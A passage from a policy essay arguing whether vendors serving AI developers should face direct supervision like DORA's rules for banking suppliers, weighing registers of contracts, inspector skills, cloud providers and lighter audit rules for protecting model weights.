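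A similar regime for AI would give an inspector access that individual developers cannot negotiate. It could also reveal shared weaknesses. A regulator with a register of developers' contracts would have known, before the failures of 2026, that four developers used Irregular to test their models. JPMorganChase supports direct supervision of critical suppliers in finance, where it already has more bargaining power than most customers. The bank has an interest in such supervision because it might then spend less on checking suppliers itself.

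The comparison with banking has limits. DORA covers thousands of financial firms, whereas the experts who led the drafting of the EU code's security chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 developers would fall under its strictest duties. A vendor might give up a handful of AI customers to avoid inspections, leaving developers with fewer products. A register of the companies that protect model weights would also be very valuable to a foreign intelligence service, so the regulator would have to guard it as carefully as developers guard the weights.

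DORA's main concern is also keeping financial services running. A regulator with that priority might press a developer to add a backup identity provider, even though a second provider would make theft easier. Rules for AI vendors would have to prioritise preventing theft and tampering, and inspectors would need the skill to recognise a badly protected signing key or update system. Without that skill, their inspections could add little to the certificates vendors already hold.

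The case for direct supervision is strongest for cloud providers, because they store the weights and control many of the safeguards around them. They also already face inspectors under DORA. For smaller vendors, a lighter rule could achieve much of the benefit. Each developer would keep a confidential list of the vendors that could reach its weights, and an independent auditor would check the contracts and watch a rehearsal of cutting off a vendor's access. Illinois could add this to its audits without regulating any vendor directly.
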